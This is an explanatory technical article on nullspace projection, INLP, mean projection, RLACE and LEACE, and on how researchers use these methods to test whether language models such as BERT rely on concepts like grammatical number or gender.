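# Nullspace projection for causal tests of concept representations in language models

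## What an intervention on a hidden concept is meant to show

Researchers use nullspace projection to test whether a language model, a neural network that learns to predict words from their context, relies on a particular concept. The concept may be the grammatical number of a noun, the language of a passage, or whether a request should be refused. The method assumes that the model encodes the concept along certain directions in the vectors of numbers it computes for each word. An experimenter estimates those directions, removes or reverses a vector's component along them, lets the model finish its computation, and compares the new prediction with the original.

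The method comes from work on fairness. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) aimed to remove information such as gender from word vectors so that a classifier using them could not rely on it. Within months, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the same projection in *Amnesic Probing* to ask what a language model would predict if it lost access to information such as parts of speech.

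### Hidden activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The model's layers then revise these vectors in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden activation, or h. Most of the early projection experiments used Google's BERT. Its base version has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 120 hidden activations. BERT learned by filling in masked words from the words on both sides, so experimenters mask the word whose form they want to study.

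Each layer contains two components. Attention carries information from one token position to another, while a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms each position on its own. Neither component replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026):

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

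The formula leaves out some rescaling. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. In a 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, Elhage and colleagues described how every component reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to it.

Because the residual stream is additive, an edit to h at layer 6 stays in the stream, and every later component at that position receives the edited vector. But the edit changes only that vector, so if the concept is also encoded at another token position, attention can copy it back at layer 7.

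### Reading a concept is not the same as using it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from hidden activations. For grammatical number it takes the form

probability of "singular" = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter runs labelled sentences through the model, keeps the model's own weights fixed, and fits only w and b. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about number in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

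One reason to use a linear probe is that a more flexible classifier can memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the classifier rather than the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews tests with randomly assigned labels in which non-linear probes memorised their training examples more readily than linear ones. Another reason is that a linear probe resembles the first step the model's components take when they read from the residual stream.

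A probe's good score does not show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov points out that the probe and the model learn separately, and that the probe's training does not involve the model's predictions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

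A probe can read a property from a network even when that property could not have helped with the network's training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject. Subject number never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still read it from the sentence vectors with 76% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 77% to 82% for encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. The encoders were pre-transformer networks and the probe had a hidden layer, so these figures do not carry over to BERT.

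Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. Using the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction step, a linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a token began a phrase. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). That test was lenient because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the word was masked, removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. A probe identified part of speech only somewhat more accurately (92%), but removing that information cut accuracy on visible words from 94% to 62%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal harmed word prediction.

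Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. They treat readability as necessary but not sufficient for use. It is necessary only in the sense that a model can't use information that no classifier could extract; a concept that a linear probe misses may still be present in non-linear form. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* accordingly recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

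### The geometry of removing a direction

A probe's score depends on h only through the dot product w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose w has length 1. Then w·h measures how far h extends in the direction of w, with a minus sign if it extends the opposite way. Multiplying w by that number gives (w·h)w, the component of h along w. Subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and the probe's dot product with the result is w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0, because w·w = 1. For a w of some other length, one divides the subtracted term by the square of that length.

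In two dimensions, let w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and let h = (4, 2). Their dot product is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so the component of h along w is (2.4, 3.2), and subtracting it leaves (1.6, −1.2). A second activation, (−0.2, −3.6), has a dot product of −3 with w, and subtracting its component along w also leaves (1.6, −1.2). The two activations started on opposite sides of the line through the origin perpendicular to w, and projection moved both to the same point on that line. If the probe classified them as singular and plural before, it now gives both the same output. Subtracting the first activation's component twice would instead have moved it across the line to (−0.8, −4.4), the same distance away on the other side, with a dot product of −4.

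The line is the nullspace of w, the set of all vectors x for which w·x = 0. When b is zero, the line is also the probe's decision boundary. Concepts often need more than one direction, in which case the k weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W. All linear combinations of those rows make up the row space of W, which is the concept subspace. The nullspace is the set of all x for which Wx = 0. Every activation splits in exactly one way into a part in the row space and a part in the nullspace. Nullspace projection discards the row space part and keeps the nullspace part.

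A matrix's rank is its number of independent directions. Projecting out 8 independent directions from BERT's 768 dimensions leaves activations that can vary in only 760, and also removes anything else the model stored along those 8. Ravfogel and colleagues chose this projection because it maps h to the nearest point in the nullspace. However, it prevents only the probe that supplied W from detecting the concept. A newly trained probe can often find the concept along another direction, so their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the procedure.

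### Removal and reversal as causal tests

The experimenter runs a sentence through the model up to some layer, which gives an activation h, and then edits h to get h̃ without changing the model's weights. The causal test compares f(h) with f(h̃), where f is everything the model computes from that layer to its output. The comparison can be between the predicted words or between the whole distributions over words.

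Millière and Buckner connect this design to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. On that account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Projection approximates holding the other variables fixed by leaving the nullspace part of h unchanged. The approximation is good only to the extent that the concept subspace contains the concept and little else.

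A removal test sets the concept components to zero to check whether behaviour depends on them. A reversal test changes their sign to check whether behaviour switches to the opposite value. Subject-verb agreement distinguishes the two well. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave BERT sentences of the form "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and counted an answer as correct if BERT assigned more probability to "is" than to "are". The correct verb is "is" because the subject is "author", even though the plural noun "teachers" is closer to the gap.

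Suppose BERT does rely on the number subspace, and that half the test sentences have singular subjects. After removal the verb can no longer track the subject. BERT may answer "is" every time or switch haphazardly between the two, and in either case about 50% of its answers will be correct. After reversal, singular subjects should call forth "are" and plural subjects "is", so accuracy should fall to near 0%. (On an unbalanced test set the figure for removal shifts: if 70% of subjects are singular, a model that always answers "is" scores 70%.)

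A fall in accuracy to nearly 0% is stronger evidence that the edit changed how number is encoded than a fall to around 50%. Accuracy of around 50% could mean that the edit removed number or that it damaged the model generally. General damage is unlikely to make nearly every answer wrong, because BERT must still process the sentence well enough to choose a verb form consistently, with the number inverted. An attempted reversal that only lowers accuracy to 50% therefore does not count as a success. Hao and Linzen interpret that result as erasure, with no evidence that the vector now encodes the opposite number.

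Reversal can also test a concept that is not itself the answer. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose a verb's number. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause and must agree with "skater". The researchers pushed the activation at the gap towards the side that marks a word as inside the clause. If BERT uses clause boundaries as English grammar does, this should make "are" more likely, because the verb would then agree with "officers". A push the other way should make "is" more likely. The experiment can therefore check the direction of each change against grammar, rather than only whether accuracy drops. All layers of the BERT models encoded the boundaries, but the edits had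 the predicted effects only in the middle layers.

When neither test has an effect, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy of the information. In "The author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, so BERT may still have this information after number is erased at "author". Hao and Linzen accept that their approach can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can't show that it doesn't.

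### The choices an experimenter makes

The first step is choosing the training data, which determine which encoding the probe can find. Lasri and colleagues learned one projection for grammatical number from nouns and another from verbs. Applying the verb projection to nouns did no harm, and neither did applying the noun projection to masked verbs. Careful data selection can also keep the probe from learning a related concept. Ravfogel and colleagues put every verb in their training sentences in the past tense so that the clause directions would not also capture agreement, since English past-tense verbs other than "be" do not show number.

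Next the experimenter estimates the directions and decides how many to remove. The directions can come from repeatedly trained probes or from the difference between class averages. Removing too few leaves part of the concept readable, while removing too many also erases unrelated information. The number Elazar and colleagues removed ranged from 22 for the ends of phrases to 738 of BERT's 768 for syntactic dependency labels.

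The strength, α, sets how many times the edit subtracts the concept component. Subtracting it once removes it, and subtracting it twice reflects the activation. Some experimenters use larger values, and Hao and Linzen tried up to 5. The reference point is where the concept component is counted as zero. In the two-dimensional picture it was the origin, but a probe with a non-zero constant b has its boundary elsewhere, and the average activation may be at neither place. An edit that flips the component's sign relative to one of these points may therefore not flip it relative to another.

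The experimenter must then choose layers and token positions. Lasri and colleagues found that erasing grammatical number at the noun hurt agreement only up to BERT's eighth layer, while erasing it at the masked verb hurt agreement only after the ninth. An edit at the wrong layer for its position would have suggested that BERT does not use number.

Controls measure how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the activation. The usual control projects out the same number of randomly chosen directions. This can overturn a result. In two of the three cases in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random projections hurt the model's performance on its main task more than INLP did.

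The interpretation of the result depends on every earlier choice in the experiment. A drop after removal that clearly exceeds the random control is evidence that the model depends on something in the removed directions, at that layer and position, for sentences like those in the test. It takes further argument to show that the model depends on the concept itself rather than something correlated with it in the data.

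## Finding the directions with repeated classifiers

Before researchers trained classifiers to find a concept's directions, they picked the directions by hand. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, an older kind of representation that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They listed ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because a word like "man" has other uses, so they took the single direction that accounted for most of the variance among them. They then set the component along that direction to zero in words that ought to be gender-neutral, such as "receptionist".

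Much of the gender information survived the edit. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards "he" or "she" before the edit and trained a nonlinear classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of them. It predicted the original lean of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% for unedited vectors. The word "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that people cannot guess all the directions that carry a concept, so INLP keeps the projection but learns the directions from labelled data.

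### The procedure

Suppose the concept is grammatical number. The experimenter collects hidden activations from one layer, labels each one singular or plural, and sets some aside for testing. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call it w₁.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w₁.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations. Its weight vector, again scaled to length 1, is w₂.
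4. Subtract the component along w₂, and continue in the same way.
5. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance on the held-out activations.

The output is one matrix, P_N, that removes all the collected directions at once. Ravfogel and colleagues say the loop runs until no further classifier can succeed, though their pseudocode takes the number of rounds as an input.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example of why one round is not enough. Suppose the representation h = (y, y) contains the label y twice, and the classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projection leaves (0, y), so the old classifier becomes useless, but a new one can recover y from the second coordinate without any loss. A classifier that weighted both coordinates equally would have removed both copies in one round. In 58 of the 60 small trained networks Jiang tested, a classifier retrained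 after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of its starting accuracy.

### Why the projections combine into one

In the two-class case, each new weight vector is orthogonal to all earlier ones, so their dot products are zero. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier by adding a multiple of a training example to the weights at each step. If the weights start at zero, the finished w₂ is therefore a weighted sum of training examples. By the second round, every example lies in the nullspace of w₁, and so does any weighted sum of them. Hence w₁·w₂ = 0.

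The proof by Ravfogel and colleagues assumes a convex loss, weights that start at zero and training by stochastic gradient descent. A penalty on the length of the weights also leaves them with no component along w₁, whatever their starting values, provided that training reaches the optimum. This is because such a component would increase the penalty without changing any prediction on the projected data.

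Orthogonality makes the algebra simple. Write the first projection as P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and w₁w₁ᵀ is the matrix that turns h into (w₁·h)w₁. Applying the second projection after the first gives

P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₂·w₁)w₂w₁ᵀ

and the last term is zero. After k rounds with two classes,

P_N = I − Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the k unit vectors. The order of the rounds no longer matters, and the result is itself a projection: applying it twice gives the same vector as applying it once.

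Products of projections do not have this property in general. For example, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) are not orthogonal, and the vector (0, 1) has no component along w₁. Removing its component along w₂ gives (−0.48, 0.36), so this second step introduces a component of −0.48 along w₁, which could not happen if the two directions were orthogonal. A second pass through both projections would shrink the vector further, to about (−0.17, 0.13).

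In exact arithmetic an experimenter could build P_N by multiplying one nullspace projection after another. But a computer rounds the entries of each product, and over many rounds the errors accumulate. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore store the row-space projections wᵢwᵢᵀ and add them up. Call the sum S. For any vector x,

xᵀSx = Σ (wᵢ·x)²

which is zero only if x has no component along any of the wᵢ. The nullspace of S is thus exactly the set of vectors that all the classifiers ignore. In each round the software computes that nullspace and builds a fresh projection onto it. The result is a valid projection even when the training software has not produced perfectly orthogonal weights.

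A common alternative is to use QR decomposition to convert the collected directions into orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space, then subtract the component along each vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes this procedure and equates it with INLP's projection.

With more than two classes, a classifier has several weight vectors, and each round removes the whole space they span. The number of rounds then no longer equals k, the number of directions removed.

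### Linear guardedness

The loop is meant to make a set of activations guarded, a property that Ravfogel and colleagues define for any family of classifiers. Activations are guarded for a concept with respect to a family if no classifier in that family predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common label. Linear guardedness is the case where the family consists of all linear classifiers.

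Accuracy can miss remaining information if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of the subjects are singular, and a classifier's estimated probability of "plural" ranges from 2% to 40%. The classifier always answers "singular" and scores 90%, the same as a constant guess, but its probabilities may distinguish likely plurals from unlikely ones. A stricter definition rules out this case by requiring that no linear predictor achieve a lower loss than the best constant prediction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses this definition, which comes from work on LEACE, a method that computes its projection in closed form.

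Guardedness also describes a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across all the biographies but still readable among those of nurses. If women's activations lie on the positive side of some direction in one profession and on the negative side in another, the two patterns cancel in the full dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues partly addressed this by training each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports the same problem in its experiments, where low linear readability overall did not generally mean low readability within a class. An experimenter who removes grammatical number should therefore also test whether it remains readable within each sentence type.

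### The word-embedding test

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP in 2020 on GloVe, a set of word embeddings. They took the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she", and 7,500 with almost no lean. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. This was almost guaranteed, because the labels came from each word's component along the he–she direction. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%. The classifier trained in each round distinguished all three classes, so 35 rounds may have removed more than 35 directions.

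One comparison tested whether INLP had simply removed more than earlier methods. It matched ten rounds of INLP against the removal of ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between two gendered words. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54.4% after INLP and to 80.7% after the hand-picked removal. The gap supports learning the directions from data, although ten rounds of a three-class classifier could remove more than ten directions.

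After the 35 rounds, a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Traces of gender also remained in the words' neighbours. INLP lowered the correlation between a profession's lean and the share of its 100 nearest neighbours with the same kind of lean from 0.852 to 0.734. The geometry of projection helps to explain this. Removing one direction changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along it, so two words that lean equally far towards "he" stay exactly as far apart as before.

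In a footnote, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that a different nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine that compares vectors by distance, fell to chance after INLP. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the experiment on the same training and test words and did not reproduce this result. The linear classifier reached 55.03% accuracy, close to the original figure, but the distance-based one reached 94.42%. The accuracy of a distance-based classifier depends on a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, so failure at one setting is weak evidence that the information is gone.

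### How many directions to remove

If an experimenter stops removing directions too early, the test may miss a concept that the model relies on. Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network, including transformers, on small tasks, two of which were reporting whether the bits so far contained an odd number of ones and combining permutations. On these two tasks, removing a single classifier direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own would suggest that the networks barely used the information. Jiang then ran INLP until accuracy reached chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task, removing the larger subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of the network's accuracy above chance. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

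Removing too many directions is also misleading. On a third task, tracking the depth of nested brackets, INLP hit the limit of 100 directions in every kind of network. Removing 100 random directions destroyed 31% to 64% of the accuracy above chance, so the effect of the concept was hard to separate from general damage. Jiang therefore also compared the two removals at 32 directions. In the transformer, removing INLP's directions destroyed 83% of the accuracy above chance, and removing random ones destroyed about 4%.

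In larger models, classifiers often still perform above chance after INLP has removed a reasonable number of directions. Jiang repeated the experiment on two pretrained models with 768 dimensions, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 directions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar result for directions that indicate whether a model's output is correct. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random correct case above a random incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. In five models, AUC started between 0.77 and 0.94 and was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds of INLP. Removing the first direction lowered AUC the most, and removing later ones lowered it less and less.

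Yet in the same five models, a method called RLACE brought AUC to about 0.5 by removing one learned direction. RLACE trains the projection against a classifier that learns to recover the concept. The contrast suggests that INLP is inefficient because the best direction for classifying is not necessarily the best one to remove. Suppose two classes differ along two dimensions, one much noisier than the other. A good classifier relies mostly on the less noisy dimension, so projecting out its weight vector leaves most of the difference along the noisier one. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this by using class averages.

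Experimenters usually stop when a newly trained classifier's accuracy on held-out activations is close to chance. They don't use training accuracy because a linear classifier with 768 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of 769 activations. They also have to decide how close to chance the accuracy must be, because a strict threshold may add dozens of directions that each carry very little information about the concept.

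Even a strict cutoff has a serious blind spot. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that each round shortens the activations as long as it finds a new direction along which they still extend. For a unit vector w,

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² − (w·h)²

If the loop collects as many independent directions as the space has dimensions, P_N becomes the zero matrix and every activation becomes the zero vector. No classifier can then beat a constant guess. Accuracy at chance therefore doesn't show whether the projection removed only the concept or everything the model had stored. Elazar and colleagues came close to this extreme when they removed 738 of 768 directions for dependency labels.

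For that reason, the cutoff should be paired with a measure of how much other information remains. In a test on tweets, Ravfogel and colleagues tracked how well a classifier could still predict sentiment as INLP removed information about the writer's dialect. Sentiment accuracy fell little during the first 180 rounds and more sharply after that. They acknowledged that their number of rounds was somewhat arbitrary and suggested choosing it based on how much accuracy one is willing to lose.

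Damage can also begin in the first round. Kumar and colleagues show that a classifier may put weight on features merely correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated features help separate the hardest examples by a wider margin. Their illustration has one axis for profession and one for gender. A gender classifier should point along the gender axis, but suppose the correlation tilts it to w = (0.6, 0.8), with profession as the first coordinate. Two people with the same profession and different genders have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projection turns these into (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56), so their profession coordinates, which were equal, now have opposite signs.

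A profession classifier that did not use gender would predict the same profession for both people before the projection and different professions after it. In an amnesic probing experiment, the resulting drop in accuracy would look like evidence that the classifier used gender. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing. Across four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation between task and concept grew. Balancing the training data so that other properties do not vary with the concept is therefore as important as the choice of k.

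### What nonlinear classifiers recover

Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for vectors that feed into a linear classifier. An activation in the middle of a transformer feeds into further layers, whose nonlinear MLPs might use information about the concept that INLP does not remove.

The remainder can be large. Iskander and colleagues applied INLP to BERT's representations of short biographies and then trained a neural network with two hidden layers to predict the subject's gender. Its accuracy was 95.77%, compared with 99.32% before the removal. They proposed iterative gradient-based projection, which replaces INLP's linear classifier with a small neural network f whose output is zero at its decision boundary. The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which f increases fastest at h, and it can differ from one activation to the next. Each round moves the activation to

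h′ = h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

If f is linear with no constant term, the gradient is w everywhere and the formula reduces to nullspace projection. If f is a network built from piecewise linear units, the step takes h to the boundary of the linear piece it started in. On the biographies, this step lowered the gender classifier's accuracy to 69.72%, while a separate profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.89% to 78.80%. Gender was still considerably predictable, but far less so than after INLP.

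Later methods try to remove every kind of statistical dependence between the representation and the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several earlier methods, including INLP, with a range of nonlinear classifiers. Across two sets of experiments on BERT, the best earlier method left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method reduced accuracy to approximately chance, but it also removed other information.

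Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that loss of other information. They train an encoder that turns each activation into a new vector z, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from z and the concept label. Training also penalises any dependence between z and the label. On biographies encoded by BERT, this brought gender accuracy down to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At a similar level of removal, profession accuracy with Akbari and colleagues' method was 56%, or 61% when the method had access to the profession labels. Simai and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and complete independence between z and the label, and assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation.

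The encoder's output z is a new representation, so an experimenter running a causal test cannot simply substitute it for h and let the language model continue. To intervene during text generation, Simai and colleagues decoded z once with the original label and once with the desired one, then added the difference to h. This changes the concept's value instead of removing the concept.

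## Finding the directions from class means or in closed form

In each round, INLP removes the direction that a classifier finds best predicts the concept. But making the concept unreadable requires removing the direction along which the classes' average activations differ, which is usually a different one. Methods that compute this direction from the averages often need one projection where INLP needs a dozen or more.

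Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common, with average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The difference in means, δ, is (2, 0). Suppose also that within each class both coordinates have a variance of 4 and a covariance of −3, so when one is unusually high, the other tends to be low. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and on its own doesn't help distinguish singular from plural. But a classifier can use it to cancel noise in the first. When the second coordinate is low, noise has probably raised the first, and adding a fraction of the second corrects for this. The best weight vector here is w = (0.8, 0.6).

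INLP projects out w. Since δ·w = 1.6, the projection subtracts 1.6w = (1.28, 0.96) from the difference in means and leaves (0.72, −0.96), which has length 1.2, or 60% of the original difference. INLP therefore needs another round, and in two dimensions a second round reduces every activation to zero. Projecting out (1, 0) instead removes the whole difference in one step and keeps the second coordinate.

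Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, for linear regression, the best direction to remove generally differs from the direction of the best predictor. The best direction to remove is the covariance between the activations and the label, which for two classes is a multiple of δ. The best predictor is that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix.

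### The equal-means theorem

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that activations are linearly guarded for a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The theorem holds for any number of classes and uses the stricter, loss-based definition of guardedness, which it applies to every convex loss. A loss is convex if its value at the average of several outputs never exceeds the average of its values at those outputs. The usual training losses for linear classifiers, including the logistic loss, are convex.

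One half of the proof shows that if the singular and plural means are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a predictor that gives the same output for every activation. A linear classifier has output w·h + b, so its average output on the singular examples is w·(singular mean) + b. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss on those examples is at least the loss at that average output. The same reasoning applies to the plural examples. If the means are equal, the average output is the same for both classes, and a predictor that always gives that output has a loss at least as low as the classifier's.

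The other half shows that when the class means differ, a linear classifier can always do better than a constant prediction. In the two-class case, the best constant prediction under the logistic loss has w = 0 and b set so that the predicted probability of "singular" equals its frequency p. At that point, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is −p(1−p)δ. Unless δ is zero, moving w a small step in the direction of δ gives a lower loss than the best constant prediction.

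A linear edit therefore guards a two-class concept only if it sends δ to zero. EleutherAI's post *diff in means*, from the research group behind LEACE, describes neutralising this direction as both necessary and sufficient. INLP also cannot guard the concept on its training data until δ is a linear combination of the directions it has collected.

The theorem applies to the activations used to compute the means. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee does not automatically extend to unseen data. It also notes that a logistic probe fitted to the same activations must have an AUC of exactly 0.5, so a chance score there is no evidence of success. The experimenter needs separate activations to test whether the erasure worked.

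### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, turned the difference in means into a removal method called mean projection. For two classes it is

h′ = h − (δ·h / δ·δ) δ

The formula maps δ to zero, so the two classes have the same mean after the edit. On the GloVe vectors of gendered words from the original INLP experiments, a single mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

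With n classes, the method removes n − 1 directions. For male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words, Haghighatkhah and colleagues used the differences between the neutral mean and the other two means. Accuracy fell to about 34%, close to the one-third expected from guessing, while INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%. Such differences are generally not orthogonal, so an experimenter should remove the whole space they span in a single projection.

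The single projection also disturbed the rest of the embedding space less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43. INLP's 35 rounds raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of this improvement came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender, since one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478.

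After mean projection, a small neural network could still identify gender with 81.6% accuracy. Classes with equal means can still differ in how their activations spread around the mean. If singular activations lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and plural ones at −3 and 3, both classes average zero, but the distance from zero still identifies the class. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method that tries to match the classes' whole distributions. Its matching step does not enforce equal means, so the method first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

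Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a dataset has ten plural activations at (−1, 0), nine singular ones at (1, 0) and one singular outlier at (1, 20). The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 2), so their difference δ is (2, 2). Projection moves the plural activations to (−0.5, 0.5), the nine ordinary singular ones to (0.5, −0.5) and the outlier to (−9.5, 9.5). The class means are now equal, but the sign of the first coordinate still classifies 19 of the 20 activations correctly.

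This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. The outlier lies so far on the wrong side that any convex loss penalises it enough to cancel the gain on the other 19, so training settles on a constant prediction. Accuracy counts the outlier as only one mistake. He and colleagues make the same point about AUC. A linear score can have an AUC above 0.5 even when the class means are equal, as the first coordinate does in this example, with an AUC of 0.9.

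Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also proposed replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that any plane through it leaves as many activations as possible on both sides. They proved that this method's worst case is close to the best possible. Finding a Tukey median in hundreds of dimensions takes a great deal of computation, so they used means in their experiments and recommend them in practice.

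### Learning the projection against a classifier

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues introduced RLACE, which finds the direction by solving a minimax game. A classifier is trained to lower its loss on the projected activations, while a projection that can remove only k directions is adjusted to raise that loss. With squared error, the game has an exact solution, the covariance direction described above. With logistic loss, they found no closed form. Projection matrices are also hard to search over, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. They therefore searched over all such averages, alternating gradient steps between the classifier and the matrix, which in practice led to a matrix close to a true projection.

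On BERT's representations of short biographies, removing one RLACE direction lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. Removing one INLP direction left it at 99.0%, and it took about 100 INLP directions to reach 53.2%. The number of rounds INLP takes is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. Accuracy at predicting profession was 79.1% before any removal, 78.9% after removing the RLACE direction and 71.9% after removing the 100 INLP directions.

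### LEACE

Mean projection and RLACE are orthogonal projections: they subtract the component of h along a direction, which moves h at a right angle onto the space that remains. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the means equal but usually changes the activations less. Let μ be the mean of all activations. Let M be a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the class labels. The edit is

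h′ = h − M⁻¹QM(h − μ)

It works from right to left:

1. Centre: subtract μ from h.
2. Whiten: multiply by M.
3. Project: multiply by Q, which keeps only the part that covaries with the concept.
4. Unwhiten: multiply by M⁻¹ to return that part to the original coordinates.

The result is what LEACE subtracts from h. (If the activations do not vary at all in some direction, M has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

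For two classes, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − [v·(h − μ) / v·δ] δ, with v = C⁻¹δ

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector v points in the same direction as the weights that linear regression would find for the label. LEACE thus uses the best predictor's weights to measure how much to subtract, but subtracts along the difference in means. INLP uses a classifier's weights for both purposes, and mean projection uses δ for both.

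In the earlier example, μ is zero and v points along (0.8, 0.6). Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, turning (h₁, h₂) into (0, h₂). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, whose average does not depend on grammatical number, and this gives (−0.75h₂, h₂). The first coordinate has a variance of 5, including the contribution from the gap between the classes, so mean projection changes the activations by an average squared distance of 5, compared with 2.75 for LEACE.

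This is consistent with the fact that an orthogonal projection maps each point to the nearest point on a given plane, because here the plane can vary. Guardedness requires only that the edit send δ to zero, so LEACE can choose the plane that requires the least movement on average. A projection that moves points onto a plane at a slant is called oblique. As with an orthogonal projection, applying it a second time has no further effect.

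Belrose and colleagues proved that no affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) achieves linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change than LEACE. This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance. Because the result concerns the average, single activations may move further under LEACE than under mean projection. For example, mean projection leaves (0, 2) unchanged, while LEACE moves it to (−1.5, 2).

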